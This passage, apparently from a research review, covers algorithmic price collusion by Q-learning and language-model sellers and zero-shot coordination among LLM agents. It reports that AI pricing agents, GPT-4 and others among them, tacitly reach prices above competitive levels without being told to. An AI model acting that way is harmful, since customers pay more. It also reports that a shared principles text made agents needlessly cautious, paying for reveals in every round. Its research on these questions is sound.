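To find out why the sellers failed, Eschenbaum and colleagues traced where each pair of policies would lead from every possible combination of previous prices. In two training runs that ended at the same high price, one pair of sellers returned to that price after any disturbance, while the other could get stuck elsewhere. When the researchers matched a seller from one run with a seller from the other, the new pair could end up at several outcomes, none of which was the high price both had charged in training.

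The folk theorem helps explain this, since many strategies can support the same price. Suppose one seller responds to a price cut with three rounds of low prices and another responds with five. If the two are matched and a cut triggers both responses, the first seller raises its price after three rounds while the second is still charging a low one. The first may treat this as a new cut and lower its price again. Two sellers that had settled on the same price can therefore be unable to return to it after a cut.

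### Sellers that cannot react to a rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues then simplified the sellers so that each remembered only its own last price. This left each seller with 20 possible situations to learn about instead of 400. In training, these sellers still reached high prices in some markets, mainly those with higher costs. When they were matched with new rivals, their profits were almost the same as in training.

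This result is less surprising given that a frozen seller looking only at its own last price will charge the same sequence of prices from a given starting point, whatever its rival does. It is more surprising that such sellers learned high prices at all, since neither could respond to a price cut by the other.

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, offers one explanation, which he calls self-punishment. A seller's table might lead it to keep its price low for a while after a single price cut, so the seller learns that cuts reduce its profit even though its rival never responds.

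*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes another way for prices to stay high without threats. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, and each estimates how well each price pays using only its own past results. While both charge the high price, each learns that it pays well. One then tries the low price, finds that it pays even better, and switches. Its rival soon does the same, and profits fall. Both sellers' estimates for the low price fall too, but their estimates for the high price are still favourable because they have rarely tried it since they switched. Both go back to the high price, and the cycle starts again.

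Randomness can break this link between the two sellers. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied sellers that did not know they had a competitor. When both used the same kind of learning rule with no randomness, they always ended up charging the high price. When both kept exploring at random at a constant rate, they never did so in the long run. When their exploration gradually died out, they only sometimes charged the high price.

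Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Under the one Calvano and colleagues use, sellers that ignore each other cannot collude, because neither can punish the other. Customers pay the high price either way. In the two-price market, a rival that worked out that a seller always charged 1.925 could undercut it and earn 0.3679 a round instead of 0.3375, with no risk of retaliation.

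A high price that two sellers maintain by reacting to each other may not last when one of them moves to a new market, because it needs a rival with compatible reactions. A seller whose high price does not depend on its rival's behaviour can keep that price after the move.

### Re-matching a thousand pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the largest test with frozen policies. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for 2 million rounds each in Calvano and colleagues' market, with its original 15 prices. They then formed 2,000 new pairs from sellers trained in different runs and tested each pair from all 225 possible starting points.

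The price index fell from 0.669 with training partners to 0.134 with new ones, a drop of 80%. In prices:

training partners: 1.473 + 0.669 × (1.925 − 1.473) = 1.775

new partners: 1.473 + 0.134 × (1.925 − 1.473) = 1.534

Customers therefore paid about 24 cents less on a product that had cost 1.78, a saving of 14%. More of them would also have bought something. The demand formula implies that, if both sellers charged the average price, the share of customers buying would rise from 83% at the higher average to 93% at the lower one. The failure to coordinate helps customers here, though the same failure would cost the supermarket chain and the dairy wholesaler a good deal.

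These figures are also closer than they look to those of Calvano and colleagues, who found a profit index of 0.85 with training partners and about 0.20 with new ones. If both sellers charged the average price, the index here would be about 0.87 and 0.22, respectively.

Prices with new partners varied widely around the average. Some pairings fell to the lowest price available, others ended up at various prices above it, and 7.4% finished below the competitive price. Sellers did no better when the researchers paired them with new partners that had learned the same price. Their index was 0.138, so disagreement about which price to charge cannot explain the collapse.

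Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the collapse to unvisited situations. Late in training, each pair moves through the same few combinations of prices, and a new rival quickly takes a seller outside them.

A seller makes most of its random choices early in training, when its rival is also choosing at random much of the time. The estimates from that period therefore describe a rival that behaves very differently from a trained one. This limits what a seller can learn from having tried everything at some point, even though Calvano and colleagues set their main experiment so that each estimate would get about 20 updates from random exploration alone.

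If the explanation is right, adding more prices should weaken coordination, because the sellers spread the same amount of practice over more situations. The price index with training partners fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller effect, with a profit index of 0.70 at 100 prices. Calvano and colleagues trained their sellers until the policies were stable, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million rounds in every case, so some of the decline in the price index may reflect unfinished learning.

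### A punishment strategy or a habit of the pair

Researchers agree that these sellers reach high prices with their training partners and mostly lose them with new ones, but they disagree about what keeps the prices high. Some think each seller has learned to punish price cuts. Others think the pair has settled into a shared pricing pattern, and that prices return to their old level after a disturbance because the two sellers' tables happen to lead there.

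Calvano and colleagues defend the first view. Besides the forced price cuts, they cite a correlation of 0.76 between the strength of sellers' responses to a cut and their profits across learning settings. They also found that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further in the next round. In their view, this makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were drifting back. Their later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, reaffirms that sellers which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also reports that Q-learning sellers learn to punish price cuts, and that the most successful ones learn win-stay, lose-shift.

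Den Boer and colleagues showed that the price pattern does not prove that the sellers are using a punishment strategy. In their example, sellers A and B each charge the low price only if A alone did so in the last round. The researchers then force A to cut its price once.

| Round | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High |
| 1 | Low (forced) | High |
| 2 | Low | Low |
| 3 | High | High |

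This looks just like punishment followed by forgiveness. A gains 0.0304 in round 1 and loses 0.1146 in round 2, so the cut is unprofitable. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could earn more by charging the low price in every round. A test that forces only A to cut would not reveal that nothing deters B.

Den Boer and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of learning sellers that could charge only the two prices. Both sellers learned win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of pairs, and in another 2% both learned to respond to any price cut by charging the low price forever. In about 4%, both always charged the low price. The remaining 53% were not in equilibrium, meaning at least one seller could have done better by changing its strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Many of the high prices were therefore not sustained by effective punishment of price cuts.

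Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran several tests on their 1,024 pairs, first repeating the original test, in which one seller is forced to cut its price. As before, the rival nearly always responded, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when the researchers forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also responded with a lower price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. They note that this can happen in an equilibrium, so it does not rule out punishment, but that human cartels do not work this way.

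The return to the old price was also weak evidence. In 89% of pairs, the two tables led to the same final price or cycle from all 225 starting points, so prices would have come back after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their own runs and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random numbers, prices still returned to their old levels 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained sellers, though they took almost three times as long.

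The researchers also matched each trained seller with a programmed rival that kept its price high until the seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77% undercut this rival within four rounds and triggered the permanent price cut. The test is not fully conclusive, because a seller whose own pair had settled on a price slightly below the rival's might have triggered the cut just by returning to its usual price.

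A seller that had learned to compete sensibly should tend to lower its price when its rival does, but the responses in the learned tables correlated only weakly with the most profitable ones (0.18 on average). The tables were still large enough to hold a punishment strategy. The researchers wrote two such strategies by hand in the same format, and both worked as intended.

The most important test was whether a seller could profit by undercutting its partner skillfully. When the partner's policy is frozen, a computer can find the seller's best response exactly, because only one seller is making decisions and it faces just 225 possible situations. The best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by an average of 17.5% against the partner it had trained with. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already using a best plan, and in only one pair were both doing so. A seller that cuts its price once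 and then returns to its old policy loses money, but one that anticipates its partner's reaction and keeps adjusting can earn much more. Prices stayed high because neither seller ever tried this kind of sustained undercutting.

By contrast, Calvano and colleagues reported that both sellers were playing a best response in about half of the runs in their main experiment, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation considered only single-step changes, whereas theirs allowed a completely new plan. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. Running both calculations on the same tables would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method and how much from the training.

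The collapse with new rivals does not settle the dispute, because sellers that had learned to punish could also fail with strangers, as in the example of the sellers with three-round and five-round responses. The 17.5% gain is better evidence because it involves no strangers and shows that the threat of low prices does not deter a capable opponent. The sellers may still punish in a limited way, since their reactions do make a simple price cut unprofitable. Their behavior may be best described as a shared habit that discourages simple undercutting but doesn't stop a more skilled opponent.

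Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, still build on the punishment view, which they explicitly treat as an assumption with some empirical support. During training, they penalise a seller for pricing differently after a rival's cut than it does otherwise, and this greatly reduced collusion. That result would be expected under both views, because a joint habit that depends on both sellers' last prices would also be disrupted if the sellers stopped reacting to each other.

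### How far the results reach

All of the re-matching experiments above used Q-learning with tables, two sellers and one form of demand. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Sellers that use neural networks might behave differently, because a neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, while a table treats every situation separately. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that most of their tests would also work on sellers that use neural networks, but they have not tried this.

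The sellers also trained with only one partner each. In Overcooked, training with varied partners made agents much better at working with unfamiliar ones. The same kind of training might produce sellers that can keep prices high with unfamiliar rivals, which would be bad for customers.

In other ways, the experiments probably make coordination easier than it would be in a real market. The re-matched sellers used the same learning method, settings and list of prices, while firms that developed their software separately would share much less. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model sellers reached sustained high prices after an average of 195 rounds, but a language-model seller and a trained Q-learning seller never did. The language model tried to establish higher prices, and the Q-learning seller did not respond. When Q-learning sellers faced people in *Algorithmic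 and Human Collusion*, results varied greatly because the people used different strategies.

Slow learning is another obstacle to collusion. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds add less than 0.1% to the present value of a firm's total profits, while these sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in June 2026 concludes that competition authorities do not yet have reason to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or design them to collude. A firm could train its algorithm offline before entering the market, but the re-matching experiments suggest that high prices learned this way would mostly disappear when the seller met its actual rival, at least while both policies stayed frozen.

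## Pricing agents that keep adapting after deployment

Firms can let their pricing software keep learning after deployment. The software can then drop responses that fail with a new rival, and if both sellers' software does this, prices may return to a high level.

### Re-matching with learning switched on

The sellers that Calvano and colleagues re-matched with new rivals kept learning but no longer explored at random. Their profit index dropped to about 0.20 after the change, then rose again and settled somewhat below the original 0.85. This took less than a tenth of the time their original training had taken. Turning exploration back on restored the index to its original level.

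A seller can learn without exploring because bad results change its choices. Suppose its table favours a price of 1.80 in some situation because its old partner charged about the same. The new rival charges 1.60 there, so the seller earns less than it estimated, and its estimate for 1.80 falls. After enough such rounds, another price has the highest estimate and the seller switches to it.

The recovery was quick only by the standards of Q-learning. Luo and colleagues put it at roughly 40,000 rounds, which would take about 14 months if prices changed every 15 minutes and four and a half years if they changed hourly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes an algorithm that learns to collude from scratch faster than Q-learning, but it still needed 50,000 hourly price changes, or nearly six years.

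### Choosing a policy and a learning speed

In a re-matching experiment, the researcher decides what each seller brings to the market. Luo and colleagues instead asked what firms would choose if each expected its rival to choose well too. They used the same two-firm market with 15 prices and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers, which gave them 1,000 policies.
2. They scored each policy by its profits with its training partner, and again by its profits against the rival strategy that would earn the most from it.
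3. They picked out three types of policy using these scores.
4. They combined each type with a fast, a medium and a slow learning rate (α of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005). A randomly filled table with the fast rate made a tenth option.
5. They drew one policy for each option and played the options against one another, making sure that no policy met its own training partner. They repeated this with 40 sets of policies and 100 starting points for each set.
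6. They treated the resulting payoffs as a higher-level game, or meta-game, in which each firm picks one option, and looked for its Nash equilibria.

| Type of policy | Profit with training partner | Profit against the most damaging rival |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robust colluding | Top third | Top third |

Two simple pricing rules show why the last column matters. A seller that always charges the high price does well with a partner that does the same, but a rival can undercut it in every round. A seller that copies its rival's last price does equally well with that partner, and a patient rival earns the most against it by keeping its own price high.

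### When learning sellers return to high prices

When both firms had costs of 1, Luo and colleagues found an equilibrium in which both choose the fast learning rate and a colluding policy that a clever rival could exploit. Pairs that made this choice but had not trained together had a profit index of about 0.70 after 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. In another equilibrium, firms choose at random, picking that same combination about half the time and robust policies, mostly with slower learning, the rest of the time. The index was then about 0.50. Pairs that had trained together could exceed 0.80 with little or no further learning.

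The best learning rate depends on the policy. An exploitable policy needs to change quickly once a rival starts undercutting it. A robust policy is already good, so fast learning is more likely to spoil it than to improve it.

Collusion did not last when one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8. The low-cost firm gains more from undercutting, and in equilibrium it nearly always chose a less colluding policy with slow learning. Its rival mostly chose robust policies, also with slow learning. Even equal costs of 0.8 led to less collusion than equal costs of 1, because both firms had more to gain from a price cut. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 0.76 even when one firm's costs were twice the other's, but their sellers had trained together with identical settings. Luo and colleagues assume that each firm knows the other's cost, but real firms often do not.

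A shorter horizon also reduced collusion. If only the first 3,000 rounds (about a month) count, firms have less time to recover from early losses, which makes robust policies more attractive, and less time to adapt to each other.

The sellers' initial profit estimates had a similar effect. The researchers rescaled each seller's table of estimates without changing the price it favoured in any situation. Optimistic estimates matched the profits of successful collusion, so a seller earning only competitive profits soon tried other prices. With pessimistic estimates, competitive profits did not fall short, so the seller kept its prices. When firms could choose between optimistic and more pessimistic tables, the equilibria contained only robust policies with the more pessimistic tables. Optimistic fast learners did well with one another, but robust rivals exploited them.

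Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with upper confidence bound (UCB) learning, which scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus for rarely tried prices, and picks the price with the highest score. UCB sellers colluded more than Q-learning sellers overall, but they were also easier to exploit, and a Q-learning seller that started from a random table was a best response to most of them. A firm might therefore have little reason to choose UCB, even if two UCB sellers would collude with each other.

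### Why learning and frozen sellers give different results

The results for sellers that keep learning are consistent with the collapse seen when policies are frozen. Luo and colleagues found that two separately trained Q-learning policies could earn less than competitive profits if neither adapted. The policies contain little that helps with an unfamiliar partner, and most of the recovery comes from learning after the sellers are paired. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the recovery in Calvano and colleagues' study the same way.

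Learning speed explains some of the remaining difference. Calvano and colleagues' sellers used a learning rate of 0.15, while the fast learners in the meta-game used 0.5 and were colluding within 10,000 rounds.

The choice of strategy matters at least as much. Against a rival drawn at random from the ten options, even the best option earned the equivalent of an index of only 0.41. Reaching 0.70 requires both firms to choose fast learning and an exploitable policy, and each would do so only if it expected the other to. The firms that configure the sellers therefore face the same kind of coordination problem as the sellers themselves. Collusion between strangers can be a stable choice for both firms in the meta-game, but this does not show that firms would arrive at it.

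### Newcomers in a settled market

A new seller can often watch an incumbent's prices before entering a market. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) gave a newcomer this advantage. It stored 4,000 observations of the settled market before entering, then kept a separate store of its 400 most recent experiences. A neural network learned from both, drawing more heavily on the recent experiences whenever the newcomer's average profit fell below a threshold.

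The newcomer quickly learned to exploit an incumbent with a fixed policy. It also learned to collude with one when its reward gave some weight to the incumbent's market share. The researchers then temporarily lowered the incumbent's price to just above the competitive level. The newcomer cut its own price at once, settled at a new level, and adjusted again when the incumbent returned to its old policy. An ordinary Q-learning seller in a similar test did not cut its price enough and lost most of its customers.

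The incumbent in these experiments never learned from the newcomer, so the results show how one seller can adapt to another but provide less evidence about two sellers adapting to each other at once. In a separate test, Grondin and colleagues trained two Q-learning sellers together and let one of them explore for longer. That seller earned more in the long run because it could still learn after its rival had settled on a fixed strategy, and could then exploit that strategy.

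Repeated entry and exit disrupted collusion more than any other change Calvano and colleagues made to the market. They let a rival enter and leave at random while the sellers were learning, with stays that averaged 1,000 or 10,000 rounds. The profit index fell below 0.60, although prices remained well above the competitive level.

### Language-model sellers

A language-model seller can adapt without changes to its weights because the text it reads changes each round. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Each agent read up to 100 rounds of past prices along with its own sales, profits and notes. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they could communicate only through prices. Their prices still ended up above the competitive level, and some exceeded the monopoly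 price. Sellers that changed prices every 15 minutes would complete 300 rounds in about three days.

When Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more.

Small changes in instructions also affected prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. When the prompt emphasized protecting long-run profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% when the agents were told that undercutting a rival can increase sales. Adding an active entrant that behaved randomly pushed prices below the competitive benchmark under both prompts.

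Luo and colleagues tested whether practice with one partner would help a language model with another. They gave GPT-5-mini a record of earlier games in its prompt, then matched it with new opponents for 50 rounds, with four possible prices. Without this record, the model charged the competitive price unless the game started at a high price. Two versions given records reached nearly full collusion against copies of themselves and against each other. One had practised with a robust Q-learning policy, and the other with a seller that copied its rival's last price. The second version could also restore high prices after a long stretch of competition by repeatedly offering them until certain opponents followed. The test was short and the opponents all used the same model, but it suggests that practice with a responsive partner can carry over to a new one.

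### Mixing different models

Competing firms may well buy agents built on different models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a language model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion reached prices 21% above the competitive level, about the same as two copies of the larger model, but took 458 rounds instead of 195. Other differences between the sellers reduced the increase further, to 10% when one was instructed to consider only immediate profit and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices.

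The pairings with a Q-learning seller never settled. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when that seller was frozen and 8% above it when the seller kept learning. These pairings ran for only 1,000 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning sellers need when re-matched with each other, so prices might have recovered with more time.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* studies markets with four sellers, using small, inexpensive models with little or no reasoning. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The table covers the last 50 of 200 rounds, with 20 runs per market.

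| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT sellers' index was negative because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that some customers chose to buy nothing.

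Across all the markets, including two-by-two mixes with GPT, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Gemini raised prices in its mixes because it always opened at 3.00 and stopped cutting at a higher price than the others did. Most price changes came early. Gemini changed its price in half of rounds 2 to 30 but in only 8% of later rounds, and Claude did so in 27% and 3%. After round 30, both usually left their prices unchanged when a rival undercut them. Sellers that priced slightly below Gemini therefore earned more than it did, so a firm whose agent restores high prices may be helping its rivals.

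### Fast and slow learners

Adaptation can also be one-sided. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. One language-model agent revised its prices every 25 rounds using a summary of its own results. Against four standard learning algorithms, it earned 71–72% of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting them. In markets without language models, algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle, so the agent was exploiting rivals that were still far from settling.

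A language-model agent can also coordinate quickly with an unfamiliar rival if it sees that rival's prices. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired such an agent with a program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without sales. From round 3, the agent charged the same price as the program. They split the customers, which counted as a sale, so the program raised its price and the agent followed. By round 21, both charged the highest price allowed.

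These two kinds of adaptation affect customers very differently. When two sellers saw each other's prices, customers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. They kept 72–84% when the other type of agent undercut a standard algorithm, and 95% when two agents of that type competed. The language-model seller's advantage also depended on a slow rival. In another test, an algorithm that used the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned took 71% of the profit from a language-model agent.

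### Paying for learning at live prices

Grondin and colleagues show how much slow learning can reduce an agent's total reward in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After a million rounds, an agent that stopped exploring early and never fully learned to cooperate had earned about 17% more total reward than one that learned to cooperate perfectly but took longer.

Re-matched sellers mainly lose collusive profit. At an index of 0.20, each firm in the two-seller market earns about 0.246 a round, compared with 0.320 with its training partner and a competitive profit of 0.223. Customers benefit from the lower prices until the sellers recover.

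The supermarket chain and the dairy wholesaler would lose more while their agents learned to deal with each other. Each failed negotiation costs the two firms a combined 20 cents a litre, and no customer gains. If the agents needed 1,000 failed negotiations, each over 5,000 litres, before they learned, the firms would lose $1 million.

Online sellers can change prices every 15 minutes and complete 10,000 rounds in about three months, while a buyer and a supplier that negotiate once a week would need 192 years. Slow trial-and-error learning is therefore more likely to restore collusion between online sellers than to repair a failing supply relationship. Agents that adapt within a few dozen rounds, as some language models do, could narrow that gap, but repairing a relationship with weekly negotiations would still take months.

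## Language-model agents meeting unfamiliar partners

Language models seem better able than agents that learn only from rewards to deal with a new counterparty from the first message, without months of failed negotiations. They can read a market's rules before they act and ask what a price includes. They have also learned human conventions from their training text, such as a preference for round numbers.

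However, the same text contains many conventions, and more than one may fit a new situation. Two models can each follow the convention that seems obvious and still choose different ones.

### Finding focal points

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how well more than 20 models find focal points. They used 28 multiple-choice questions in which each respondent tries to give the same answer as an unseen partner. Earlier researchers had put these questions to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The measure is based on the chance that two randomly chosen respondents match. If six out of ten people choose one option and four choose another, that chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 47%.

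Models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the models favoured central options and people used a wider range of cues. When the researchers asked them for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or beat the human results. Models from the same family agreed with each other more often than models in mixed groups did.

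Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had randomized the order.

Aharon and colleagues also used a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. For each disc on a board, two players each choose which of them should get it. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. The researchers paired GPT-oss with the recorded choices of human players. The 20-billion-parameter version averaged 28.5 points, and its human partners averaged 18.8. The 120-billion-parameter version also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged 32.0. The larger model coordinated better, but almost all of the gain went to its human partners.

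### The Cat and Dog game

The most direct test is *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Its main example is a simpler variant of the guessing game with numbered bulbs. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, tries to guess which. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob can then guess or take a reward of 0.5 for not guessing. A correct guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The two players share every gain and loss.

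A lit bulb could mean either animal. If p is the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice intended and he always guesses, signalling is worth:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A stranger is equally likely to read the signal either way, so p is 1/2 and the signal is worth 0 on average. Removing the wall reduces the payoff by 5 but lets Bob see the animal, so the pair is certain to earn 5. Alice should signal only if p is above 3/4.

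The agents were told in their prompts that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score in those pairings. Even so, most pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that it had no real reason to prefer one code over the other, considered removing the wall, and decided that a possible 10 was much better than a sure 5. It used the light to mean "cat", reasoning that acting goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 took the light as a warning, which suggested a dog, and guessed wrong without ever considering declining to guess.

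Some models sent signals that carried no information at all. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, consistently turned the light on whichever animal it saw.

The researchers also asked five models to write programs that could play both roles. The programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both Alice and Bob, 2.41 when paired with another program by the same model, and −0.51 when paired with a program by a different model. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with one another and −1.63 with those of other models.

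Cat and Dog is one of nine small tasks in the study. The table shows how often two copies of the same model failed when they chose their moves turn by turn.

| Task | What the pair has to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal the animal or pay to reveal it | 53% | 9% |
| Matrix game | Choose a row and a column that meet at a rewarded cell | 34% | 22% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with one best code | 23% | 10% |
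| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | Signal a card, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Ad hoc conventions | Build up a code over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad hoc, scrambled | The same, without knowing which signal the partner sees | 8% | 14% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap places through a one-lane tunnel | 0% | 2% |
| Permuted levers | Pull the same lever, with different numbering for each player | 2% | 2% |

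Hayler and colleagues argue that models should almost never fail at tasks this simple, and by that standard both models did badly on seven of the nine tasks. The tasks do not distinguish between the possible causes. A model may fail to detect that it has no shared code with its partner, or it may reason poorly about how the partner will interpret a signal.

### Renaming and translating the game

A model that understood Cat and Dog would play the same way however the game was worded. The researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light and, in a separate test, translated the whole description into German. Neither change affected the payoffs, but both changed how models played. With coloured lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, two smaller models that had nearly always removed it, did so less often. In German, Qwen3-14B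 became more likely to end the game for 1 point.

Translation can also reverse a code. Many of the programs matched signals to animals in alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two firms whose agents read the same marketplace in different languages could therefore end up with opposite codes, even if both follow the same rule.

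In another test, the researchers told each model that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a settled idea of the natural code could have used it to earn the full 10. GPT-5.2 acted as if it had such a code, removing the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. But its behaviour was not consistent enough to provide one, and as Alice it nearly always turned the light on for both animals.

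### When names help and when they mislead

In Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C, and the second player sees this move before choosing their own. In the symmetric version, playing B guarantees 8 if the second player responds sensibly. Playing A for one card and C for the other earns 10 if both players assume the same code. The two codes are equally good, so methods such as other-play, which ignore the names of cards and moves, earn only 8. Nearly all the language models' programs matched card 1 with A and card 2 with C, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 when paired.

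The original version of the game has only one code that always earns 10, with card 1 matched to C and card 2 to A. Different models playing together averaged only 6.48, even though a single best answer should make coordination easier. Some programs used the best code, while others still followed the alphabet.

Hayler and colleagues built another game around the same clash. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a big red arrow points to a different one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying one. Either rule would have worked if both models had used it. Trading agents could face a similar choice between a supplier labelled "recommended" and one that is a cent cheaper.

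Shared meanings worked best in a hinting game, in which one player has to point out a card in a partner's hand by showing a card of their own, such as one with the same number. Models that chose their moves turn by turn did about as well as people and used the same strategies. The programs did poorly because they fell back on sorting cards by name or position.

### More capable models and longer reasoning

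Stronger models were not consistently better partners. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B found the best way to play Cat and Dog with a stranger, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often concluded that its partner would use the same code.

The newest models in the study did better with more reasoning, though they started from very different levels. The table shows how often each model removed the wall when playing Alice.

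| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A firm that upgrades to a more capable model may therefore get one that works less well with unfamiliar partners, and would have to test it to find out. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

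### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose a short text for independent developers to agree on and put in their agents' prompts. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary code, meaning one that an equivalent code could replace, and any division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. The text doesn't mention any particular game, so it is closer to the shared high-level ideas that Treutlein and colleagues favoured than to an agreed code.

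The researchers tested the text in Cat and Dog with all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, at five games per pairing. The average score was 3.3 without the text, and every pairing averaged exactly 5 with it. Giving the models worked examples from other games raised the average only to 4.3, and some pairs still lost games.

The text lowered the failure rate in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The gains were smaller for the programs, which improved clearly in only two games. The text did not raise scores in a reduced version of Hanabi, where most failures had come from mismatched assumptions about hints. For example, one player took every hinted card as safe to play when the partner had not meant that.

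The text can also make agents too cautious. In the ad hoc conventions task, a pair can pay to reveal the answer in early rounds, establish a code, and then signal for free. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 over ten rounds and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both paid for a reveal in every round and scored 50. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would keep paying for inspections after years of good deliveries.

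Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure would be. In Brittle Bridge, the penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points. The text raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, because each agent often waited for the other to cross. But its average score improved from −150 to −16, because slow crossings replaced the collapses.

Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write and revise such texts automatically, keeping those that raised scores in two of the games. The resulting text is about a third as long as the handwritten one and favours actions that would make sense if the partner interpreted the situation in any of several plausible ways. It worked better than the handwritten text for Grok 4.1 Fast and gave modest gains in pairings of programs written by different models.

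The agents in all of these tasks share a goal, so none could gain by ignoring the principles while its partner followed them. In a negotiation, a firm might well gain by doing so.

### One-word messages

Unlike the agents in Cat and Dog, trading agents can often talk to each other. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested how much a one-word message helps in a four-player stag hunt. If all four players hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hares instead, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. So hunting the stag is worthwhile only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others join in. If they decide independently, each has to be at least 67% likely to join, since 0.67³ is about 0.3.

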